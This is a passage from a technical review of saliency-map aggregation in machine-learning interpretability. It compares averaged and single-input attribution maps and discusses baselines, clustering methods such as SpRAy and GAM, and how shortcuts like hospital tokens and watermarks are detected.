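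To see whether a network could recognise the hospital from the image, the researchers trained one to do only that. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images. They then made maps for 100 NIH images. The network's last convolutional layer divides an image into 7 by 7 regions, and the researchers calculated a score $Y$ for each hospital system from the activations in each region. A softmax turned the three scores for the region in row $i$ and column $j$ into a probability:

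$$P_{ij}(\text{NIH}) = \frac{e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{NIH}}}}{e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{NIH}}} + e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{MSH}}} + e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{IU}}}}$$

Averaged over the 100 images, these probabilities were high in many regions, especially the corners. Zech and colleagues also counted the regions in each image that gave NIH a probability of at least 95%. The count averaged 35.7 of the 49 regions and ranged from 21 to 49. Since every image had at least 21 such regions, the evidence was widespread within single images too. The averaged map alone couldn't establish this, because a broad average could also come from images that each have a few decisive regions in different places. However, a region in the network's last layer also responds to the parts of the image around it, so the counts don't mean that 21 separate patches of each X-ray would identify the hospital.

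The single-image maps highlighted a more specific feature, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But the researchers calculated these maps differently, taking $Y^{\text{NIH}} - Y^{\text{MSH}} - Y^{\text{IU}}$ for each region and then subtracting the mean over the whole image.

Suppose that 48 regions of an image have an NIH score of 5, the region with the token has a score of 15, and the other two hospital systems score 0 everywhere. The probability of NIH is then 98.7% in the ordinary regions and almost 100% in the token's region, so a map of probabilities looks nearly uniform. A map that subtracts the mean NIH score across regions gives the token's region +9.8 and every other region −0.2. The other regions look irrelevant in this map, although each gives NIH a probability of 98.7%.

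Zech and colleagues changed the formula to make the strongest features stand out among so many positive regions. The averaged and single-image maps therefore differ in both formula and number of images, and the formula alone could explain why one highlights most of the image and the other a token. Values in the single-image map can also change when the probabilities don't. Adding 10 to all three scores in a region lowers its value by 10 but leaves its probability the same. A clean comparison would apply both formulas to the single images and to the average.

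A hospital that saw only the single-input maps might cover the tokens and expect the shortcut to disappear. The average and the counts suggest that it would survive. Zech and colleagues conclude that the network didn't need the token, and suspect that it could use subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images. A reader who saw only the average would know that the corners mattered but not that they contained a token.

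Neither kind of map shows that the pneumonia networks used the shortcut, because both were made from the network trained to recognise hospitals. Better evidence comes from an experiment that varied how common pneumonia was in the training data. When 5% of patients from each of Mount Sinai and NIH had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the share was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

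Some shortcuts aren't confined to one part of the image. Another network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy. The emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves. Inverting an image changes every pixel, so a map of important locations is a poor way to find the problem.

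### A thousand lung scans per class

Parikh and Mathew (2023), in *COVision*, trained a network to sort chest CT slices into COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy, with 95.8% accuracy. They made Grad-CAM maps for 1,000 test slices of each disease, scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the maps within each class. The pneumonia average was highest near the centre of the lungs, while the COVID-19 average was more scattered and higher towards the outer edge. They conclude that the lesions themselves follow these patterns and that radiologists can use this to improve their diagnoses.

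The averages support only the claim that, across these slices, this network's evidence for COVID-19 lay further out than its evidence for pneumonia. To show that the lesions themselves lay further out, the researchers would have to compare the maps with outlines of actual lesions, which they don't report doing.

The averages are even less informative about individual patients. Suppose every map is either entirely central or entirely peripheral, and that 60% of COVID-19 maps and 40% of pneumonia maps are peripheral. The two averages have opposite patterns, but a radiologist who diagnosed equal numbers of each disease by position alone would be right only 60% of the time. Suppose instead that every COVID-19 map has 60% of its weight at the edge and every pneumonia map has 40%. The averages would be the same, but position would separate the two diseases perfectly. Reading the average as a description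 of each patient would again be the ecological fallacy, so the researchers would need to count how many single maps are mostly peripheral to find out which case is closer to the truth.

The claim that COVID-19 lesions are more scattered has a similar weakness, because compact lesions whose location varies from patient to patient would also give a scattered average. The mean entropy of the single-patient maps would show whether lesions are scattered within individual patients.

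Alignment is another concern, because Parikh and Mathew resized the slices but describe no step that aligns the anatomy. Misalignment blurs both averages and wouldn't by itself make them differ. But the slices come from different heights in the chest, and the averages could differ if the typical height differs between the two classes.

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, published both averaged and single-input maps for a network that detects Alzheimer's disease. They aligned every scan to a standard brain and explained the same output, the score for Alzheimer's disease, for both patients and healthy people. Across patients, much of the relevance fell in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus. But the pattern varied so much between patients that the researchers call the individual patterns "fingerprints".

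Their results support saying that this network often relies on the temporal lobe, but not telling a particular patient that the hippocampus decided the diagnosis, unless that patient's own map shows it. Even then, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues' retraining tests suggest that the pattern in the map may partly reflect the particular trained network rather than the patient.

### Saliency in the expected place

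Auditors often take high saliency outside the expected region as a sign that a model will fail on new data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, began with the same assumption and ended up doubting it. They trained networks on data in which a shortcut predicted the label, then tested them on data in which the relationship was reversed. They used three tasks:

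- In artificial images, the network had to tell one cross from two, and a box in one of the bottom corners gave away the answer.
- In chest X-rays from two sources, the network looked for an enlarged heart. One source supplied 90% of the positive cases in training but only 10% in testing.
- In a second set of X-rays, the network looked for pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front.

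The researchers tried ordinary training and five methods that use an outline of the expected region. "Masked" training shuffles the pixels outside the region. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the shuffled and the full image. The adversarial method trains the network so that a second network can't distinguish those representations. GradMask and RRR penalise gradients outside the region.

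The averaged maps combine integrated gradients for 500 test images and ten training seeds. The researchers took absolute values, smoothed the maps and removed values below the median. For the numerical test, however, they scored single-image maps and averaged the scores. To score a map, they selected its highest pixels, as many as the expected region contains, and measured their overlap with that region by the Jaccard index (shared area divided by combined area). The table gives the integrated-gradients results for the two X-ray tasks.

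| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the artificial images, saliency tracked generalisation well. The ordinary network relied on the box and had an AUC of 0 when the box changed sides, while networks whose saliency moved away from the box did better. But even here, networks trained with masking learned the task although their averaged map still highlighted the box.

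On the X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap and AUC across all the trained networks. The table shows slightly more support for a link in the heart task, where the three training methods with higher AUC than ordinary training also had higher overlap under one saliency method. But of those three, Masked training had the highest AUC and the lowest overlap, and under the other two saliency methods its overlap was lower than that of ordinary training.

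The pneumonia task is the clearest case in which averaged and single-input maps lead to different conclusions. In the averaged maps, ActDiff appears to move saliency from the shoulders and abdomen to the lungs, and the AUC rises from 0.20 to 0.68. This suggests that the network has learned to use the right part of the image, but saliency's overlap with the marked areas of pneumonia in each image falls from 0.05 to 0.02. One sentence in the paper describes a minor increase, but its table shows a decrease with all three saliency methods. The AUC can rise while the overlap falls because saliency can move to the lungs and still miss the disease. Across many patients, the marked areas together cover much of the lungs, but in one patient the pneumonia may fill only a small part of one lung.

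The researchers also averaged the maps for correct and incorrect predictions separately. The two averages differed clearly for the artificial images but not for the X-rays, so the averages did not obviously help in deciding which diagnoses to distrust.

These results are a good reason not to judge generalisation from the location of saliency, but they don't show that the maps were unfaithful. A network can use a shortcut inside the expected region, and the direction of the X-rays changes the appearance of the whole chest. There is also some evidence that saliency location and generalisation are related. When the researchers removed the shortcut from the data, ordinary training gave both a higher AUC and a higher overlap (0.93 and 0.42 for the heart, 0.76 and 0.10 for pneumonia). However, the test images changed as well, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training without the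 shortcut. Viviano and colleagues also note that they tested only small medical datasets with large shifts.

An overlap score is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformative map would score. If the expected region covers a fraction $m$ of the image, a map with random scores has an overlap of about $m/(2-m)$. This overlap is 0.33 when the region covers half the image, the same as the ordinary network's overlap in the heart task.

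### Using the average as a baseline

A random map is an easy opponent. A harder one is the averaged map itself, because it contains everything that the single maps have in common. To test whether single maps add anything, a researcher can score both on each input with the same measure $Q$ and take the difference:

$$d_i = Q(A_i, x_i) - Q(\bar{A}_{-i}, x_i)$$

Here $\bar{A}_{-i}$ is the average over all the other inputs that the model puts in the same class. Leaving out input $i$ matters in small samples, where including its own map would noticeably improve the average. $Q$ can measure faithfulness, such as how far the output falls when we replace the highest-scoring parts of the input, or localisation, such as overlap with an expert's outline. If the mean of $d_i$ is clearly above zero, the single maps contain useful information about their own inputs.

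If a single-input map is no more accurate for its input than the averaged map, it may still contain information specific to that input, but with too much noise. Averaging removes noise, which gives the averaged map an advantage unrelated to the input. A second control gives each input the map of another input chosen at random from the same class, which is as noisy as the real map. A single map that is more accurate than the swapped map but less accurate than the average does contain information specific to its input, though the average is still the better map to use for that input.

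In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) set up this kind of comparison for tabular data, where alignment is not a problem. They rank features by importance, either separately for each input or once by mean absolute attribution, then replace them in that order and record how the model's performance falls. They also add four pure-noise features to the data. Features that rank below the noise are probably unimportant, so differences between rankings beyond that point are not very informative.

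Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used a related baseline for images in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They averaged the experts' outlines of disease from the training and validation images and used the result as the prediction for every test image. They compared this average with eight saliency methods by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the highest-scoring pixels fall inside the outline.

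For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the fixed map scored 0.142 and the saliency methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224. Four methods were significantly worse than the fixed map, three were not significantly different, and only XRAI was better. For pneumonia, the fixed map scored 0.465, and again only XRAI scored higher, at 0.519. Networks trained to locate the disease scored 0.404 for pneumothorax and 0.596 for pneumonia.

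XRAI did well, but its maps changed too little when the researchers randomised the network's weights. The fixed map was also a hard baseline for the other methods to beat, since it uses experts' outlines that the classifiers never saw. An average of the network's own saliency maps might be easier to beat. The scores measure agreement with experts, not faithfulness to the network.

### Centre bias

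Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a blob in the centre of the image can score well on localization tests without any model. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* used such a baseline in 2017 in its "pointing game", which tests whether a map's highest point falls on the right object. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), a fixed central blob scored 48.9, 55.9 and 46.7 on three collections of photographs. Class activation maps scored 62.4, 70.8 and 60.5, about 14 points higher. The single-image maps therefore add information about where the object is, but the blob achieves most of their score without using the image.

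Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested maps for localisation and faithfulness on a network that detects AI-generated pictures among the photographs customers attach to product reviews. They used 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region. To test faithfulness, they blurred in turn the parts of the photograph that each map scored highest, and measured how much further the network's score fell than with a random map.

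| Map | Agreement with the edited region | Faithfulness advantage over a random map (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.170 | – |
| Central blob | 0.462 | +0.037 (−0.055 to +0.098) |
| Best map for agreement | 0.466 | +0.155 (+0.124 to +0.193) |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | +0.176 (+0.139 to +0.220) |

The central blob matches the best real map on agreement but shows no clear advantage in faithfulness. Occlusion shows a clear advantage in faithfulness but doesn't match the best map on agreement. A researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that the blob explains the network better than occlusion does, even though the blob doesn't use the network. The blob's high agreement score comes partly from large edits, which almost have to include the centre. It scored 0.925 on the eight largest edits, against 0.743 for the best real map, but 0.290 on 58 small edits, against 0.336.

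The faithfulness results depend on the network and the test. No map did better than a random one on an earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real and so gave hardly any positive output to explain. Replacing regions with an average colour instead of blurring them also reversed the result for one family of maps on that detector. Kuturin and colleagues did not test average-colour replacement on the detector in the table.

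Scores at the border of an averaged map need to be compared with a baseline, as scores at the centre do, before bright edges count as evidence of a shortcut. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a comparison of networks that classify brain tumours, finds that three transformer-based models put 33–42% of their Grad-CAM scores in the outer 10% of the image. If that means a tenth of the area, the border gets three to four times the share it would get in an even map. If it means a strip one tenth of the image's width along each side, the strip covers 36% of the area, so an even map would give almost the same result.

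### How gaze researchers measure the gain

Research on human gaze has long used an average as the baseline, though its saliency maps predict where people will look in a picture, not what a network uses to classify it. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) explains that averaging people's fixations (the points where their eyes rest) over many images produces a centre bias specific to each dataset. A model's ranking can depend mostly on how it handles that bias.

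Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025), in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, build the baseline for each image from the fixations on all the other images, just as $\bar{A}_{-i}$ leaves out the input under test. They then calculate the information gain, where $\hat{p}$ is the model's probability for a location, $p_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline's, and $u_k$ is the location of fixation $k$ in image $I_k$:

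$$\text{IG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 \hat{p}(u_k \mid I_k) - \log_2 p_{\text{base}}(u_k \mid I_k)\right]$$

The best model gained 1.246 bits per fixation over the centre bias on a benchmark called MIT300, so it typically gave the places where people looked about 2.4 times the probability that the centre bias did. On another benchmark, CAT2000, the gain was only 0.493 bits, or about 1.4 times the probability. Much of the difference between the benchmarks comes from the data, since predictions from other people's fixations on the same CAT2000 image gained only 0.473 bits.

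A model can get a high raw score, such as AUC, while doing hardly better than the centre bias. On CAT2000, the older model UNISAL had an AUC of 0.860, close to the best model's 0.885, but its information gain over the centre bias was only 0.032 bits.

A good mean can also hide failures on single images. *DeepGaze II* (2016) describes a model that achieved 87% of the information gain possible using other people's fixations, yet predicted fixations on some images worse than the centre bias did. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) had already reported information gain for each image, and attribution studies should report $d_i$ the same way.

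The formula also works for attribution maps that sum to one, if there is independent evidence of which locations matter. The loss in bits from earlier, $L$, is the information gain of the single maps over their average when the important locations follow each single map's distribution. When they don't, the gain is smaller and can be negative. For example, if the average is (0.5, 0.5) and a single map is (0.9, 0.1), the single map gains 0.53 bits when the first location is the important one 90% of the time. If the two locations are equally likely to be important, the single map loses 0.74 bits, and the average is the better guide to that input.

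Gaze researchers can record where people look, but nobody can directly observe the "true" map of a network. Tests of attribution therefore have to change the input or the network and measure the effect.

### What each kind of map is good evidence for

The token maps from Zech and colleagues are good evidence that the network could use tokens, but a few chosen examples don't show how often it did. Suppose a token has high saliency in 5% of images. Someone who looks through 100 random maps has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one such case, and a reader who sees only that map can't tell whether the rate is 5% or 95%.

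Choosing the examples at random removes this bias, although a small sample can still miss a rare cue. A count over many single-input maps is better evidence of how common a cue is than a few examples or an averaged map.

Explaining a decision about one person requires a map of that person's case. If a shop rejects a refund because its detector classifies the customer's photograph as fake, an average over thousands of fakes doesn't show what the detector responded to in that photograph. The customer's own map is relevant evidence, but only if the method has outperformed the average and the fixed controls on similar photographs. Otherwise, the map may show little more than where the highest scores usually fall in fakes.

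## What can be reported instead of a single average?

Researchers can report how much the maps vary, how often each location matters, separate averages for groups of similar maps, or averages for named parts of an image, such as "watermark". Each recovers some of what the mean loses, but none recovers all of it. The best choice depends on how rare a cue is, whether it always appears in the same place, and whether anyone already suspects it.

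### Spread, median and frequency maps

The simplest alternatives still give one number for each location. A spread map shows the standard deviation of the scores across inputs, and a median map shows the middle score. A frequency map shows the share of inputs on which the score exceeds a threshold. The table compares these maps at three locations that all have a mean score of 0.3.

| Scores at the location | Standard deviation | Median | Share above 0.4 | Share above 0.2 |
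|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on every input | 0 | 0.3 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 on 60% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.24 | 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 on 30% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.46 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

A map of the spread in scores across inputs takes very little extra computation, because a program only has to keep a running total of the squared scores at each location. It shows where the mean describes few inputs well, but it doesn't separate real differences between inputs from noise in the scoring method. As inputs are added, the spread settles at a fixed value while a bootstrap interval for the mean narrows, so the spread is not an error bar for the mean.

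A median protects against a few extreme scores. *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) describes a model that outputs −x, or −x − 1,000 when x is above 0.99, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean output is −10.5 and the median is −0.5. An ordinary input with x = 0.8 therefore scores +9.7 relative to the mean but −0.3 relative to the median. The paper takes the median over the reference points used to score one input, but rare extremes distort a mean over many inputs' maps in the same way.

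If scores are normally distributed, a median needs about 57% more inputs than a mean for the same precision. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging, is a compromise. Based on the figures in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which concern averages over trained models, dropping 10% at each end requires only about 3.5% more models than a mean.

Robust summaries discard rare cues along with errors, which is the bigger problem for an audit. A median is zero for any cue that is absent from more than half of the inputs, and a 10% trimmed mean removes a positive cue that appears in only 2%. In the earlier example of four maps that each put all their weight on a different quadrant, the median map is blank because every quadrant has a median of 0. Computing exact medians also requires storing all the maps, which takes about 2 gigabytes for 10,000 maps of 224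 by 224 pixels.

Frequency maps are easy to read, but they depend on the threshold. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 changes the first location from never important to always important. *Explainable Deep Learning for MRI-Negative Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* deals with a similar problem in a group heatmap, where the cutoff can change which brain regions appear important. The researchers tried every cutoff from 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05. Frequency maps need the same check, preferably with thresholds chosen before anyone sees the result.

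### Four rankings of the same features

Okeson and colleagues compared the mean absolute score with three other summaries: the range, the "typical range" between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the share of people for whom a feature was among the three strongest. In their income model, described earlier, capital loss ranked much higher by range than by mean. Hours worked had a lower mean than capital gain but was among the top three features for more people.

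A large range can come from a single person, and the typical range helps to rule this out. In a second model, which predicts the risk of death from health data, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also ranked high by typical range, so it mattered for more people. However, the typical range misses a cue that raises the score for fewer than 5% of inputs.

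Seven of the ten developers interviewed later took part in a second study, in which they first saw the usual ranking for a model and then all four rankings. Five looked for features on which the rankings disagreed, and this sometimes led to a useful discovery. One developer traced capital gain's high mean to outliers, and another found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is almost certainly an error in the data.

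The extra rankings made the developers less sure that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this because they thought the usual ranking made people overconfident. But they didn't measure whether the developers understood the model more accurately. Everyone also saw the single ranking first, so some of the doubt may have come from taking a second look. The developers worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in practice, but the study didn't time them, and they had less than an hour to get used to the new rankings.

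### Averages of the best and worst maps

Another option is to sort the maps before averaging, so that unusual ones don't disappear among the rest. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) does this with AggAtt, a procedure for testing saliency methods.

They began by combining photographs into grids of two by two. Each photograph was one that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, and the map explained the class of the photograph at the top left. This solves the alignment problem, since the right answer is in the same place in every grid. They then gave each map a localisation score, the share of its positive attribution that fell in the correct photograph:

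$$L = \frac{\text{positive attribution in the correct photograph}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and an even map scores 0.25. The researchers sorted 2,000 maps for each method from best to worst, cut the list at 2%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 98%, and averaged the maps within each of the six groups. They kept the groups at the two ends small, at 40 maps each, because most methods behaved consistently in the middle of the list and differently at the ends.

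In the best groups, the attribution was concentrated in the correct photograph. In the worst groups, Grad-CAM and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input often highlighted other photographs with similar features, such as one of another dog breed. These highlights may be accurate, since the network received the whole grid and could have used those features.

To find definite mistakes, Rao and colleagues gave each photograph in a grid of four its own classifier, so that the other three could not affect the result. They put photographs of the same class at the top left and bottom right. Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only the top-left one could have influenced the score. RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records the output, did well on about half of the grids and gave noisy maps for the rest. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in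 Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found similar trends in deeper networks.

AggAtt needs one extra score per map and produces six pictures instead of one. It reveals only the failures that its score measures, and the worst group is still an average, so it can blend two different failures. The sorting also suits an audit of ordinary photographs, although the grids don't. For example, an auditor could sort maps by the share of attribution near the image's border and look at the highest group separately.

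### Grouping explanations by similarity

Sorting requires a score chosen in advance, whereas clustering methods group similar explanations. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) presents one such clustering method, GAM, for tabular data.

GAM drops the signs of each input's attributions and divides them by their total, so each feature has a share of the importance. It also ranks the features. If feature $i$ has shares $a_i$ and $b_i$ in two explanations and ranks $r_i$ and $s_i$, one of GAM's two distances is

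$$d = \sum_i a_i b_i (r_i - s_i)^2.$$

The clustering starts with $K$ randomly chosen explanations as representatives and assigns every other explanation to the nearest representative. In each group, the explanation with the smallest total distance to the others becomes the new representative, and the process repeats. Each representative therefore belongs to a real input, unlike an average. GAM also reports the size of each group.

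In one test, the label depended only on feature A for 75% of inputs and only on feature B for the other 25%. GAM found groups of 72% and 28%. The first group's representative gave A 94% of the importance, and the second's gave B 87%. However, weaknesses in the attribution scores carry over to the clusters. In a version of the test with equal groups, GAM found groups of 953 and 1,047 inputs with LIME, but 610 and 1,390 with integrated gradients. With DeepLIFT, the groups depended heavily on the chosen baseline.

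The distance can also miss a complete disagreement between two explanations. It is meant to be 0 when both put the features in the same order, but it is also 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), because each feature has no importance in one of them and so the products $a_i b_i$ are 0. GAM's other distance has the same flaw. This did not affect the test because LIME gave both features some importance everywhere. A squared or absolute difference is safer for sharp maps, where a watermark gets all the weight in some images and none in others.

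### How many groups?

Suppose half of the maps have all their weight at location A, 30% at B and 20% at C. With one group, the average is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With two groups, the best division by squared distance separates the A maps from the rest, and the averages are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.4). The second average still suggests that the model uses B and C together. Each average matches the maps in its group only when there are three groups. If each map is represented by its group's average, the retained share is 38% with one group, 76% with two and 100% with three.

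We can't use that share to choose the number of groups, because it reaches 100% whenever every map has a group to itself. Ibrahim and colleagues used the silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1 and compares each explanation's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. For a model that identifies three species of iris, the score was 0.65 with two groups, 0.95 with three and 0.78 with four. The three groups matched the three species except for one flower.

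The silhouette score is an average over inputs, so a group with 2% of the inputs contributes only 2% of the terms. Choosing the number of groups with the highest score may therefore merge a rare shortcut with something common. Trying several larger numbers of groups and inspecting the small ones reduces this risk, but leaves more groups for a person to interpret.

### Finding the tag on the horses

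The best-known use of clustering on saliency maps is spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied it to PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. They compared a neural network with an older image classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches.

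They computed an LRP map for each image and shrank it to 20 by 20 cells. They then linked each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours by ordinary distance, with $k = \log n$ for $n$ images. Write $W$ for the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and $D$ for the diagonal matrix with each map's number of links. The clustering uses the matrix

$$\mathcal{L} = D - W,$$

or a rescaled version of it. The number of its eigenvalues that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links, which makes these eigenvalues small instead of zero, so the researchers looked for a sudden jump from small eigenvalues to larger ones.

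The eigenvalues for the older classifier's maps of horses jumped after the third and after the fourth. The researchers identified four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other surroundings, and the other two on a copyright tag, in portrait and landscape photographs respectively. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and nobody had noticed it in years of using the collection.

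Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing images. In their examples, the classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag, and it labelled a sports car as a horse after they added one. The accuracy figures did not reveal the shortcut, since the older classifier's average precision for horses was 80%, close to the neural network's 82%.

This shortcut was also partly visible in the averaged map. For the older classifier, the map highlighted the bottom of the image and the bottom left corner, where the tags were. Averaging did not hide the tags because they were common and usually in the same area. Clustering also showed that the classifier relied on them for a distinct set of images.

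A second discovery is better evidence for the value of clustering, because the researchers had missed it when they looked through the maps by hand. The neural network partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain strips at the top and bottom of the image, which had been added to make the photographs square. Replacing the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score sharply, while sky-blue padding lowered it much less.

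In simulated data with four groups, the jump in the eigenvalues was clear when the groups barely overlapped but disappeared when they overlapped a lot, so a missing jump doesn't prove that the model uses only one strategy. SpRAy also groups maps by position, which is why one tag produced two groups. It has to compare every pair of maps (about 50 million pairs for 10,000 images), and a person still has to work out what each group means.

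### Averages by meaning instead of position

If a cue appears in different places in different images, researchers can average the saliency of only the pixels that show it. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) did this in *Global Saliency* for the ink that doctors use to mark skin before a biopsy. They trained a separate network to outline the ink in each photograph, took the mean saliency of the inked pixels, and averaged these means for each diagnosis.

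The researchers' main model gave ink more saliency in images of melanoma, a skin cancer, than in images of most other conditions. When ink had more saliency, accuracy was lower for most diagnoses but higher for melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. This suggests that the model used ink as evidence for those two diagnoses. In the training data, 58% of melanoma images had ink, compared with about 66% of all images, so the frequency of ink doesn't explain the pattern by itself. They suggest that ink may resemble dark skin pigment.

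They also trained a model on data in which ink was equally common in every diagnosis. The variance in ink saliency between diagnoses fell from 0.007 to 0.003, but the difference was not statistically significant. The models differed more clearly when the researchers blanked out everything except the ink. The main model kept the same prediction for 52% of images, while the model trained on balanced data switched to the catch-all category "Other" for 79%.

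Two thirds of the photographs contained ink, so this study doesn't test rare shortcuts. The method also requires someone to suspect the cue and to build a tool that outlines it. Pfau and colleagues trained their tool on 300 masks and judged by eye that it was as good as a person on 95% of images, but they had no hand-drawn outlines to check it against. Saliency can also have a different scale in each model, which makes models harder to compare. Two of their models had similar confidence but different distributions of saliency, so the researchers recommend rescaling each model's scores separately.

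*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* extends the idea to many named segments. For each image, its Segment Attribution Tables list segments such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark" with their mean score per pixel, rank, size and position. The tables can be combined by relative aggregation, which averages a segment's score over only the images that contain it, or by absolute aggregation, which counts a missing segment as zero. Only relative aggregation keeps the strength of a rare cue separate from its frequency, so a report that uses it should also give the number of images that contain the segment.

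The paper tests this on photographs of horses and zebras, with watermarks added in random corners of some zebra images. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra training images had one (7.5% of all training images). Accuracy was less sensitive. Even at 25%, accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by only about 3.6 percentage points, though the gap reached 50 points at the highest levels of watermarking.

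However, the shortcut was rare only in the training data. Every test image used for the tables had a watermark, and the researchers had included "watermark" in the list of names given to the segmentation model. The test therefore shows that the tables can reveal a model's weak reliance on a known cue, but not that they would reveal an unsuspected watermark in 2% of the images under audit.

The results also depend on how the segmentation model divides the image. It can miss an object, mislabel it, or outline a whole animal when only the eyes matter. The researchers had to widen each outline by two pixels because the highest scores often fell on segment edges. Averaging per pixel also favours small segments. A watermark of 100 pixels with a mean score of 0.01 ranks above a body of 10,000 pixels with a mean of 0.001, although the body's total is ten times larger. Reporting both the mean and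 the total makes this difference visible.

### A worked choice: a watermark on 2% of images

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 photographs of one class, and 20 of them carry a watermark. A corner scores 1 if it contains the watermark and 0 if it doesn't, and the object scores 0.5 in every image. The table shows each summary's value for the corners when the watermark is always in the same corner and when it appears equally often in all four.

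| Summary | Same corner | Each of four corners |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Typical range (5th to 95th percentile) | 0 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 0 |
| Full range | 1 | 1 |
| Share of images above 0.5 | 2% | 0.5% |

On a heatmap of the mean, the watermark would be at most 4% as bright as the object, so few readers would notice it. It doesn't show up in the median or the typical range. It does show up in the full range in both cases, but with real maps a single noisy pixel can produce an equally large range, so the auditor needs to look at the images with the extreme scores.

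If nobody suspects a watermark, clustering the maps is a reasonable first step, but whether it works depends on where the watermarks are. With 1,000 images, SpRAy's rule links each map to about seven neighbours. If all 20 watermarks are in one corner, each watermarked image's map has 19 others like it, and these maps can form a separate group, provided that the objects don't vary too much. With five watermarks in each corner, each of these maps has only four close matches, so at least three of its links go to other maps. Those are usually maps of images without a watermark, because they differ from it in only one corner, while maps with a watermark in another corner differ from it in two.

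The auditor could instead cut the four corners out of every map, flip them to face the same way and cluster the 4,000 pieces. The rule then gives about eight neighbours, and all 20 watermarks can form one group. A quicker option, borrowed from AggAtt, is to sort the images by the share of attribution in their strongest corner and look through the top 40 one by one. Both options assume that the cue is in a corner. If it could be anywhere, the auditor would have to divide the whole image into patches and would find many more harmless patterns.

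Once someone has recognised the watermark, averaging by segment gives the clearest description of it. The watermark is present in 2% of images and has a mean score of 1 when present. Even a low rate of segmentation errors can distort this mean score. If the segmentation model finds all 20 watermarks but also marks a blank corner as a watermark in 5% of the other 980 images, the mean score falls from 1 to 0.29. With so few real cases, a person should check every image that the model marks.

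The auditor should then remove the watermark from the 20 images and count how many predictions change. If 15 change, the estimate is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 89%. The auditor can also add the watermark to several hundred images of other classes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the sports car. This measures a related quantity, how often the watermark alone can cause a wrong prediction, and the larger sample makes the estimate more precise.
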